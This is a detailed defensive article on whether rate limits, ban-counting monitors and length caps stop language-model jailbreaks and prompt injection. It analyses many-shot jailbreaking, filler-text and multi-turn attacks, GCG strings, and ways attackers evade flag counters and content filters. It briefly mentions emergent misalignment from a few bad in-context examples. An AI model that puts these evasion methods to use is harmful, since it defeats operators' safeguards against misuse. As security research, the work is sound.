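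CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the idea in more detail. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's e-mail. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to open the e-mail, find the address and send the report. A second model reads the e-mail but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Hidden instructions in the e-mail can't add a step to the program, but they might still change the address, so the interpreter checks a security policy before it sends anything.

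Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where outside text has no influence on the plan. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Other papers disagree about how much usefulness is lost. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while *AutoDojo* lists it among defences that often reduce usefulness substantially.

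The criticism that limits distract from better designs applies mainly to prompt injection, where CaMeL protects a trusted user by separating the user's instructions from untrusted text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harmful answer is the goal, so this separation doesn't help, and an operator who uses rate limits instead gives up no protection against jailbreaks.

Even for agents, the two approaches can work together. Meta calls its rule a supplement to other security measures, partly because a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. Some limits are also a form of containment, because an agent that can send only five e-mails an hour can leak only a limited amount before someone notices. None of these critics measured whether operators who adopt limits neglect design. A cap or a counter takes little engineering, so any harm would come mostly from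 misplaced confidence.

David C also recommends monitoring alongside secure design. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts to make a model use its tools could reveal them early. This only works if the operator can see the failures, and an attacker who practises on another model produces very few that the operator can see.

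## The view that limits work only through detection and lost accounts

David C's advice to watch for failed attempts leads to the third view. An attacker who is still searching for a working prompt fails often, and an operator can see those failures. On this view, a limit is useful only if it makes attackers fail visibly so many times that they lose accounts they must pay to replace. Without monitoring, a rate limit only affects how many accounts attackers need.

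The clearest statement of the argument comes from research on e-mail spam. In the early 2000s, spammers opened accounts at free providers such as Hotmail and Yahoo, partly because other mail systems could hardly block all mail from those providers. Goodman and Rounthwaite, who worked at Hotmail's owner, Microsoft, calculated what such an account was worth to a spammer in *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (2004).

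### What a spam account is worth

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of opening an account.
- *p* is the chance that a message draws a complaint from its recipient.
- *D* is the number of messages an account may send per day.
- *L* is the number of days between sending a message and losing the account because of it.

One complaint closes the account. If it does so immediately, every message has a chance *p* of being the last, so an account sends 1/*p* messages on average and each message costs the spammer *Cp*. The daily limit *D* has no effect on this cost.

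Providers were then asking each new user to read distorted letters that software could not decipher. One of the researchers could solve eight of these puzzles a minute, which at $10 an hour put *C* at about 2 cents. Complaint records from another Microsoft service suggested that one spam message in 800 or 900 drew a complaint, and the researchers rounded this to *p* = 1/1000. That made the cost 0.002 cents a message, or $20 per million. The cheapest spammer they found charged $25 per million, and prices of $100 or more were common, which helps explain why the puzzles had not stopped the trade.

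In practice closure takes time, because people have to read their mail, complain and wait for the provider to act. A spammer can use the full allowance every day and send *LD* messages before the first complaint takes effect. After that, the chance of losing the account on any given day is *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*D*, so it survives another 1/*q* days on average and sends *D*/*q* more messages. When *D* is small compared with 1/*p*, *q* is roughly *pD*. The total is then about

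*LD* + *D*/(*pD*) = *LD* + 1/*p*.

Hotmail allowed 100 messages a day, and a survey of how quickly its users classified their mail suggested a lag of about two days. An account would therefore send about 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 messages, at a cost of $16.67 per million. Cutting the daily limit to ten reduces the total to 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 and raises the cost by less than a fifth, to $19.61 per million. No limit, however low, can raise the cost above $20 per million.

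The lower limit mostly makes accounts last longer. To send a million messages a day, a spammer needs 10,000 accounts at the higher limit and 100,000 at the lower one, but each account lasts about 102 days instead of 12. The initial cost rises tenfold, from $200 to $2,000, which might deter a spammer with little money. More accounts also give the provider more chances to notice a pattern and close them all together, but the provider has to store mail for each one. Goodman and Rounthwaite concluded that reducing *D* far below 1/*p* might mainly raise the provider's costs.

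The result doesn't hold for high limits. At 5,000 messages a day, the approximation for *q* fails, and the exact formula gives about 15,000 messages per account. Cutting the limit to 500 a day reduces this to about 2,300, which makes each message more than six times as expensive. EarthLink, an internet provider, had no daily limit. One spammer there used 343 stolen identities to send almost a billion messages, or nearly three million per account. EarthLink closed his accounts as complaints arrived, but never fast enough to stop him, and its staff spent 20 to 30 hours a week on him.

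### Charging only for an account's early messages

Requiring a puzzle for every 100 messages would raise the spammer's cost to $200 per million messages, but honest users would have to keep solving puzzles for as long as they kept the account. Goodman and Rounthwaite proposed requiring puzzles only for the first 1,000 messages. This would still cost a spammer about $120 per million, because a typical spam account doesn't survive much beyond its first thousand messages. An honest user who sends 10,000 messages also solves ten puzzles, worth 20 cents of labour, and so pays a sixth as much per message as the spammer. Tripling the daily limit to 300 messages would hardly change the spammer's cost.

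Goodman and Rounthwaite showed that a spammer gains nothing by sending innocent mail during the paid period in order to send spam for free afterward. The innocent messages use up paid puzzles too, and replacing any of them with spam gets the same amount of spam out sooner, at no greater cost or risk. The spammer's best strategy is therefore to send as much spam as possible from the first day.

They considered $120 per million only the edge of profitability, and preferred to have each new user's computer do about eight hours of background calculation. They also wanted more complaints, because the cost of a message rises in proportion to *p*. They proposed a standard button for reporting spam, along with trap addresses that no honest sender would write to.

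Some spammers responded by tracking who complained and removing those people from their lists, which lowered *p* without reducing the spam that everyone else received. Goodman and Rounthwaite suggested hiding complaints from the sender, but admitted that a spammer who controlled a mail domain could use a different sending address for each recipient and work out who had complained.

### The same calculation for a language model

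An operator of a language model can't rely on complaints to find misuse, because the user who gets a forbidden answer wanted it. The operator has to flag misuse itself, and can respond to repeated flags with a warning, reduced access or a ban, as GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes.

The following adaptation is a new derivation, not a result from Goodman and Rounthwaite, and its inputs are illustrative. Suppose an attacker sends probes, meaning trial queries, at the maximum rate of *r* a day. A share *f* of them draws a flag. The operator decides to close the account at the *k*th flag, and the closure takes effect *L* days later. The *k*th flag arrives after *k*/*f* probes on average, and the attacker can send another *rL* during the lag. An account therefore yields about

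*rL* + *k*/*f* queries.

With *k* = 10, cutting the rate limit from 1,000 a day to 100 has these effects:

| Share of probes flagged | Lag before closure | Queries per account at 1,000 a day | Queries per account at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | One hour | 62 | 24 |
| 50% | One day | 1,020 | 120 |
| 1% | One day | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | One day | 11,000 | 10,100 |

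A tighter rate limit helps most when the operator flags probes often but closes accounts slowly. If closure is instant, the limit has no effect on what an account yields. If flags are rare, the account survives for thousands of queries before the lag begins, so limiting use during the lag makes little difference. As a rule of thumb, the rate limit matters when the attacker would collect more than *k* flags during the lag, or when *rLf* is greater than *k*. For example, if an attacker sends 1,000 probes a day, the operator flags half of them, and the account closes one day after the tenth flag, the attacker collects 500 more flags during the lag.

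An operator can use the same formula to see when other changes would achieve little. In the third row, closing accounts at the first flag instead of the tenth lowers the yield only from 1,020 to 1,002, because nearly all the queries come during the lag. In the last row, a monitor that caught 1 percent of probes instead of 0.1 percent would prevent 9,000 queries per account, ten times as many as the tighter rate limit would.

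AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, from accounts exempt from bans. If each account yielded 1,020 queries before it was banned, a search of that length would use up about 650 accounts. It would use up 5,500 at 120 queries per account, and 33,000 at 20. If each replacement account cost $5, the search would cost about $3,200, $27,500 or $165,000 respectively in accounts, compared with the $330 AISI paid in fees.

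Commercial rate limits are often far above 1,000 requests a day. At 4,000 requests a minute, an attacker can send 240,000 queries during a one-hour lag. An operator with such limits needs to suspend accounts automatically, because no human reviewer would act in time.

But immediate action also gives the attacker feedback. If each flagged prompt returns an error message, an attacker can learn which prompts to drop, much as spammers learned from complaints which recipients to drop. Silent monitoring avoids this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that review traffic offline and can be more powerful than those that must respond in real time. However, silent monitoring delays the operator's response, and a rate limit then bounds what the attacker can do in the meantime.

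### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the share of flagged probes, *f*, stays constant, but attackers improve. Once they find a prompt that fools both the model and the monitor, *f* may fall from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, and an account that would have lasted 20 queries lasts 10,000, even with instant closure. These limits therefore hinder the search for a jailbreak much more than its later use.

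Limits don't even obstruct the search for an attack if the attacker runs it on other models. The attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained against other models often needed no more than ten attempts on its target, so an account that lasts for 20 probes would be enough.

The formula also assumes that flags never expire, but many counters reset after an hour or a day. If ten flags in a day close an account and half of all probes draw a flag, an attacker who tracks the count can stop each day at nine flags, after about 18 probes, and keep the account indefinitely. A counter that never resets prevents this but eventually closes honest customers' accounts too. If one harmless query in a thousand draws a false flag, a customer reaches the tenth flag after about 10,000 queries.

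Accounts aren't always independent. EarthLink's spammer used similar passwords and, for a time, the same phone number across accounts. An operator who spots such a link can close accounts that haven't been flagged yet, so each account yields the attacker less than the formula predicts.

The most serious problem is that flags on one attacker's queries may not be independent. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes the strongest case for monitoring with bans, using the example of a terrorist who needs a model's help to build a biological weapon. It proposes checking customers' passports before giving them access to a model with advanced biological knowledge. Several automatic monitors would then select the most suspicious 0.1 percent of queries for human review, and users confirmed to be misusing the model would be permanently banned and reported to the FBI.

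Suppose a terrorist needs 100 answers and the monitors have a 5 percent chance of catching each query. The chance of getting all 100 queries through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Even weak monitors would therefore catch about 99.4 percent of such attackers, because each attacker has to get past them 100 times.

That multiplication works only if each query has an independent chance of being caught. Suppose a monitor always recognises one attack method in 20 and never recognises the other 19. It still catches 5 percent of queries on average, but it catches only 5 percent of attackers, however many queries they send. Redwood Research accepts that its scheme would fail against someone who could consistently fool the monitors. The scheme relies on using several different monitors and on attackers getting few chances to practise before a ban. Redwood would test it with a team allowed to practise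 on downloaded models and mock-ups. To pass, the scheme must make it very hard for that team to send about 50 dangerous queries undetected.

Stopping 99.4 percent of attackers isn't enough when there are many of them, since about one in 200 would get through. Redwood Research suggests tracking the number of open investigations and either shutting down the service or restricting it when there are more than three. It also suggests pausing users while human reviewers look at their queries, which brings *L* in the formula close to zero.

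### Time to respond

When attackers are caught, they lose accounts, and the operator also learns about the attack and can block it for everyone. A limit can help by restricting how much use attackers get from a jailbreak before that happens.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to develop and the attacker uses it from ten accounts, each limited to 100 requests a day. If the operator blocks the method after one day, the attacker gets 1,000 uses at a development cost of $5 each. If the operator takes 30 days, the attacker gets 30,000 uses at about 17 cents each. Halving either the response time or the rate limit doubles the development cost per use, unless the attacker opens more accounts.

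Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, used lost accounts and response times to estimate risk for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to obtain a set of dangerous answers while the developer records how long they take. The developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get another. It doesn't ban them, because constant bans would waste their time and make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account by trying to evade the identity checks.

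The developer then adds the total to the time an attacker's project would have taken anyway. In an invented example, a project takes 60 days and evading the safeguards adds another 60. If 40 percent of would-be attackers would persist for 60 days but only 10 percent for 120, the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the successes. Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because each project takes so long. A developer who promised to respond within a month would have time to spare. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

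Experiments can partly answer whether developers can respond that fast. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence could learn from a single example. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each protected by a classifier that checked incoming prompts. After observing one successful example of each kind, they had another model write about 1,000 variations on it, then retrained the classifier on these and harmless prompts.

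The retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code where the example had used a simpler cipher, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12 percent after retraining on the observed examples alone and 1.3 percent after retraining on both the examples and their variations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

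These figures measure how well a defence can generalise from one example, not how long it would keep working. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody revised them after seeing the new classifier. The failures that Nasr and colleagues found in other defences appeared only when attackers revised their attacks in response to the defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works might exploit it. They also assume that the operator notices the first success, which may not happen if an attacker keeps a good jailbreak secret.

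### How fast defences have adapted since

Jailbreaks in circulation seem to change slowly enough to track. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from ten months of 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months. A version retrained every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, missed about 0.3 percent while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, and left out automatically optimised attacks. A detector trained on its own labels will also learn nothing from an entirely new attack that it labels harmless.

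*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its system of the same name, designed to detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them, reached full protection against new jailbreak methods after a median of two updates. But Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that the system never reacted to two new categories of misinformation, because the prompts used ordinary wording and only their subject was new.

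Ming and colleagues report on a system that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, uses commercially. Once staff have confirmed a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 training examples, checks them, and retrains a small classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's earlier methods took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generating the examples had little training data.

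The timing leaves out the period before anyone notices the attack. A low rate limit reduces what the attacker does each day, but it can also delay staff, who need at least 30 examples to start. If an operator flags one probe in a thousand, the tenth flag arrives after about ten days at 1,000 probes a day but after 100 days at 100 a day. Ming and colleagues also handle only single requests and single exchanges, so their results don't cover an attack spread over a long conversation.

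Anthropic gives a longer timetable for its own models, saying that adjusting its classifiers often takes one to ten days, while responding to an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. To learn of attacks sooner, it offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and pays outside firms to monitor forums and black markets.

A quick fix may also hurt honest users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that could help find and exploit software flaws. The dispute ended after 18 days, when Anthropic added a filter for the one technique that Amazon researchers had reported (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government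 ban*).

### Attackers who need only a few answers

This view depends on attackers having to come back. Redwood Research suggests that an operator might keep damage from cybercrime below $100 million by limiting its users to a combined total of about 100,000 cybercrime queries, because models mainly make hacking cheaper and thousands of people already do it for a living. The operator could therefore miss many of these queries and still stay within that limit. For biological weapons, Redwood Research assumes that one attacker needs hundreds of queries or more, and acknowledges that its argument is weaker if one to 30 good answers would be enough.

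With a 5 percent chance of detection per query, an attacker who needs 30 answers gets caught 79 percent of the time, and one who needs five gets caught 23 percent of the time. The second attacker loses almost nothing if the operator bans the account afterwards, and a patch the next day comes too late. Anthropic expects the attackers it worries about most to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says it can't be confident of this and that its protection is lower where a little guidance is enough. In those cases the operator has to stop the first dangerous answer, which neither a rate limit nor a count of flags is designed to do.

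## What a length cap takes away from an attacker

A length cap can stop that first answer if the attack needs a long prompt. It applies before the model processes the request, so it can block an attacker who hasn't yet failed ten times or lost an account. Its effect therefore depends on how many attacks need long prompts and on what an attacker can do with short ones.

### How many-shot jailbreaking uses length

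Language models pick up patterns from their prompts. A model given five English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate a sixth without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits it by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. After enough of these, the model tends to answer the attacker's real question too.

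Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0 and four other models in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting users to giving violent or deceitful answers. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and success was still rising at that length. If those prompts held 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens. A typical context window in early 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, enough for only about 15 examples of that size, so the attack became practical only when providers lengthened the windows.

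The attack also worked when the examples covered subjects other than the target question, as long as they were diverse, and when the attacker swapped or translated the labels that mark who is speaking. A filter that looks for fake dialogue might miss some of these versions. The basic attack needs an API, because chat products such as ChatGPT don't let users write the assistant's half of the conversation.

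Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) called limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. But the company wanted to keep long inputs for its users, so it looked for alternatives. The most successful one modified the prompt. Adding warnings before and after a 205-example prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent, while adding examples of refusals before it cut the rate only to 54 percent.

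### What halving the permitted length does

Anil and colleagues found that the attack follows a power law:

−E[log *P*] = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*.

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, and E is an average over questions and sets of examples. The left side falls towards zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. *C* reflects how unlikely the answer is with few examples, *α* is the rate at which more examples help, and *K* is the level that the left side cannot fall below, however many examples are used.

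If *K* is zero, halving *n* multiplies the left side by 2^*α*. For example, suppose the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question is a single word, and 256 examples give it a typical probability of 37 percent. The table shows what that probability would be if fewer examples were allowed, for two invented values of *α*.

| Examples the cap permits | Probability if *α* = 0.5 | Probability if *α* = 0.25 |
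|---|---|---|
| 256 | 37% | 37% |
| 128 | 24% | 30% |
| 64 | 14% | 24% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 7% |

Halving the permitted length makes the attack less reliable but doesn't come close to blocking it. Only the ratio of the new limit to the old one matters, so cutting a window from a million tokens to 500,000 has the same proportional effect as cutting it from 2,000 to 1,000. To defeat this attack with a cap, an operator has to reduce the permitted length by a large factor.

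The attacker can also respond by reducing *C*. With *K* at zero, the number of examples needed for a given probability is proportional to *C*^(1/*α*). Adding a second jailbreak that halves *C* therefore reduces the number of examples needed to a quarter if *α* is 0.5, or a sixteenth if *α* is 0.25. Anil and colleagues found that adding a jailbreak that tells the model how to begin its answer raised the success of many-shot prompts at every length they tried. Adding a GCG string helped greatly when there were no examples and much less when there were many.

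### Caps and training together

Training acts on the same formula by raising the number of examples an attack needs, whereas a length cap limits how many the attacker can include. When Anil and colleagues trained models to refuse many-shot prompts, *C* rose but *α* hardly changed. The attack still worked as before once it had enough examples, which is why Anthropic described the training as merely delaying it.

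A delay is more useful when there is a cap. If *α* is 0.5 and training doubles *C*, an attacker who needed 256 examples now needs 1,024, or about 280,000 tokens at the earlier average. A 200,000-token cap would stop this longer attack, though not the original. Anil and colleagues accept that training might be enough for models with a bounded context, but they doubt that it will last, because an attacker who combines jailbreaks can lower *C* again. They also cite a theoretical result that if models treat their context as Bayesian evidence, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour they are capable of. A cap directly addresses that result because it rules out arbitrarily long prompts.

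Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, worked out how much training a longer attack requires. They studied a simplified one-layer model that learns a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. The attacker corrupts *M*_test examples at the end, and the defender has trained the model against attacks that corrupt *M*_train of them. The upper bound on the model's error contains some terms that don't depend on the attack's length and one that grows in proportion to

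*M*_test² / *M*_train⁴.

A cap that halves *M*_test reduces this term to a quarter, but the defender can get the same reduction by training on attacks only 1.41 times as long. On Vicuna, training took 13.8 hours against strings of 20 tokens and 16 hours against strings of 30. If the result for the simplified model carried over exactly, those two or so extra hours of training would reduce the term as much as halving the permitted length.

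Experiments by Fu and colleagues on five open models support the general relationship for GCG. They trained the models against strings of five to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of five to 120. Success rose with the ratio √*M*_test / *M*_train, and training on 20 tokens cut the success of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30 percent. The relationship was weaker or absent for several other attacks. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded against Vicuna 84 percent of the time before training, 42 percent after training on 20-token strings and 55 percent after training on 50-token strings. Longer training strings didn't help against PAIR, presumably because it doesn't depend on a string. The longest strings in these tests come to only about 90 words, which no practical cap would forbid.

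### How newer models fare

Later work confirmed the power law, including *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B. But large commercial models have become much harder to attack with many-shot prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these prompts with two multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually, while X-Teaming uses an attacking model that interacts with the target. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

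| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

Adding more examples still helped the attack, but only slightly. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent on DeepSeek-V3. For the two commercial models in the table, a cap that eliminated many-shot prompts would block the least effective of the three attack routes but not the other two.

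Chen and colleagues also offer an alternative to a cap, SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's question. It lowered many-shot success to about 4 percent on all four models and added about a twentieth of a second to a 64-example prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, putting the same example at the start of the prompt reduced success only to 58 percent. An operator could use SafeEnd to get most of the protection of a severe cap while accepting long documents. However, the comparison used existing attacks, none adapted to SafeEnd.

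Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on who or what judges the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and found a success rate of 96 percent when they counted any answer without refusal phrases as a success. When a model judged whether the answers were harmful, the rate was 2.7 percent. The comparison within Chen and colleagues' table is more reliable because one judge scored every attack.

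### Whether length itself is the weakness

The in-context learning explanation implies that the examples make the attack succeed and that length matters only because examples take up space. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, using Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared three sets of harmful examples that filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples of roughly 1,000, 250 and 60 tokens each. At any given length, the third set contained about 16 times as many examples as the first, but success still depended mainly on the total length.

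The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models, where repeating one exchange hundreds of times was also more effective than using hundreds of different ones. Meaningless lorem ipsum text matched or beat the harmful examples. An attacker can therefore keep everything before the final question harmless, and a filter that searches that part of the prompt for harmful material will find none.

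This is a strong argument for a cap, because a cap doesn't depend on recognising the filler. But Kim and colleagues found that attack success did not rise steadily with length. When the prompt began with an instruction encouraging the model to misbehave, success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. When the prompt used continuous prose instead of questions and answers, the first peak came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

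A tighter cap can never help attackers, since they could already choose a short prompt, but it may take nothing away from them. On these models, a cap of 32,000 tokens would prevent the second rise but leave both early peaks available. Removing those peaks as well would take a cap below 512 tokens, or about 380 words, which would exclude much ordinary use. The early peaks hardly appeared when the opening instruction was harmless, so an operator might deal with them better by detecting harmful opening instructions and use the cap to prevent the second rise.

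Kim and colleagues found that the filler's topic made little difference, but two other studies found that it mattered. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) placed a harmful request in front of a long, harmless text. When the text was on a related subject, success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24 to 59 percent. Irrelevant web-page code had much less effect. Anil and colleagues found that examples from a single unrelated topic failed. Shah, Wu and colleagues also found that the request worked best at the start of the prompt and worst at the end, although Kim and colleagues put theirs at the end. The opening instructions in Kim and colleagues' prompts may account for some of this difference.

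Longer prompts also don't weaken every model. Shah and colleagues raised attack success on Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 23 to 29 percent, and success on Mistral 7B fell slightly, because the model refused less often but also became worse at the harmful task. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding the prompts of AI agents made some of them refuse more, and that performance had often dropped sharply by 100,000 tokens. An operator would need to test its own model to know which lengths are dangerous, and repeat the test with each new version.

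### Attacks that fit under any cap

Many-shot jailbreaking grew out of attacks that used only a handful of examples, which researchers had devised for the small context windows of the time. These few-shot attacks have not disappeared. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) sent 3,479 trial prompts to ten OpenAI models, using examples that present the task as an abstract pattern to complete. They report a success rate of 24 percent on GPT-5.4. Adversa AI, the security company where both researchers work, says the attack needs just ten examples. Even at 270 tokens each, ten examples would take only 2,700 tokens.

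A few examples can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* describes models that were given narrow examples of bad behaviour and then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to innocent questions on other subjects. This happened 1 to 24 percent of the time with 16 examples, depending on the model and subject, and sometimes with only two.

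Other jailbreaks use no examples. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured the length of jailbreak prompts by type. Automatically generated prompts were the longest, at 864 to 1,964 tokens, and the shortest type ran from 19 to 38. A 2,000-token cap would reject a long e-mail thread but let through every prompt in both groups.

Optimised strings are shorter still. GCG searches for a 20-token string, but *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short string and adds tokens only when the search stalls. It eventually succeeded on every test request to 40 open models, with strings that averaged 7.3 tokens. Attacking Llama 3.1 8B took about three tokens, while Qwen2.5 32B took more than 21 and a much longer search. Extra length helps the search here too, and *LatentBreak* (2025) found that success rises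 with the length of the added text when the number of search steps is fixed. But these lengths are too small for a cap to restrict.

Like GCG, this method needs access to a model's internals, and strings found on open models often fail on others. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG strings succeeded on the first try for 97 percent of requests to Vicuna, 12.7 percent to GPT-4o and 1.3 percent to Claude Sonnet 4.

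Ordinary persuasion doesn't require examples or a search. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested single persuasive prompts that used no feedback from earlier failures. These prompts succeeded 7.6 percent of the time on Claude Fable 5.1, 3 percent on Opus 4.8 and 0.4 percent on Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 rate was within a percentage point of the rate for an attack that searches through many rewritings.

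Some current models resist both short and long attacks well. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the strongest models resist the attacks in that test without relying on a short context window.

### Trading tokens for queries

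Many-shot jailbreaking needs tens of thousands of tokens but may succeed with one request, while GCG uses a short string that takes 256,000 trials to find. An attacker who can't use long prompts can often make more attempts with short ones instead, so a length cap pushes attackers towards repeated attempts, which a rate limit counts.

Shah and colleagues measured this trade directly. They gave an attacker a fixed budget of tokens for the target model to process, and asked whether it was better to spend them on a few long prompts or many short ones. Each request took about 100 tokens without filler. With a budget of *B* and filler of length *L*, the attacker gets

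*N* = *B* / (100 + *L*)

attempts. If each has a probability *p* of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Longer filler raises *p* and lowers *N*. Shah and colleagues estimated *p* for each harmful request from 100 trials, then averaged the results to find the best length. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Token budget | Best filler length | Attempts at that length | Attempts without filler |
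|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |

With the larger budget, the attacker's best plan was about five attempts with long prompts. If a cap limited filler to 1,000 tokens, the same money would buy about 45 attempts, but the overall chance of success would be lower. With no filler, it would buy 500 attempts.

Those extra attempts matter if the operator counts how many are flagged. Suppose an operator flags half of all attempts and closes an account at the tenth flag. Five attempts would draw two or three flags, and the attacker would keep the account. Forty-five would draw more than 20, and the attacker would lose at least two accounts if closure were immediate. Without a flag counter, the cap achieves much less, because 45 attempts take less than a second at 4,000 requests a minute.

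The way an operator counts usage also affects the trade. A limit on requests alone favours long prompts, because a 70,000-token request counts the same as a 70-token one. A limit on tokens takes length into account, but it misses reused examples if the operator exempts cached input. The operator could close this gap by counting cached tokens towards the limit, or by capping the total prompt length including the cached part.

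Attackers can gain from adapting their prompts to a model's answers. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3 scored 95 against known jailbreak prompts but 20 against PAIR, which adapts its prompts this way. GPT-5 scored 99 and 75 respectively, and Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on both. A length cap would do little to stop PAIR, but an account limit could at least interrupt its sequence of attempts.

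Attackers don't always have to trade shorter prompts for more attempts, because some attacks need few tokens and few attempts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plotted the success of a range of attacks against the average number of tokens they used per query. PAIR did well but used many tokens, while ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR had competitive success rates with far fewer. Where such an attack works on the operator's model, a cap doesn't force anyone to make thousands of attempts and just removes an option that used more tokens.

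### Caps on messages and caps on conversations

If an operator caps only single messages, an attacker can split a long prompt across several. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per message, an attacker could deliver 70,000 tokens of filler in 18 messages. A 20,000-token limit on the conversation would stop this at the fifth message, or sooner, since the model's replies count too. Kim and colleagues tested single prompts, so it is uncertain whether filler works as well when the model replies between pieces.

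The difference between capping a message and capping a conversation matters mainly in chat products, which store the history for the user. Software that uses an API typically resends the whole conversation with every new message, so a cap on the size of one request also caps the conversation.

Attacks like Crescendo use short messages and few tokens overall, so a cap on message length has no effect and a cap on conversation length has to be very tight. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) found that X-Teaming needed an average of 9.5 queries per success and ActorBreaker, a similar method, needed 11.7, compared with 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR, which both rewrite a single message. These figures include calls to the attacker's own model, so the target received fewer messages. A limit of 20 turns would hardly hinder such an attack, while a limit of four or five might, but it would also interrupt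 many innocent conversations.

Even a two-turn limit would not have stopped any of the successful attacks in *ADVERSA* (2026). An attacking model held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and kept pressing when the target resisted. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. It presented the request as academic research in two of the successes and as a test of a computer network in another. Fifteen conversations are too few to show that later turns are harmless, and the attacking model refused to continue in some conversations with Gemini.

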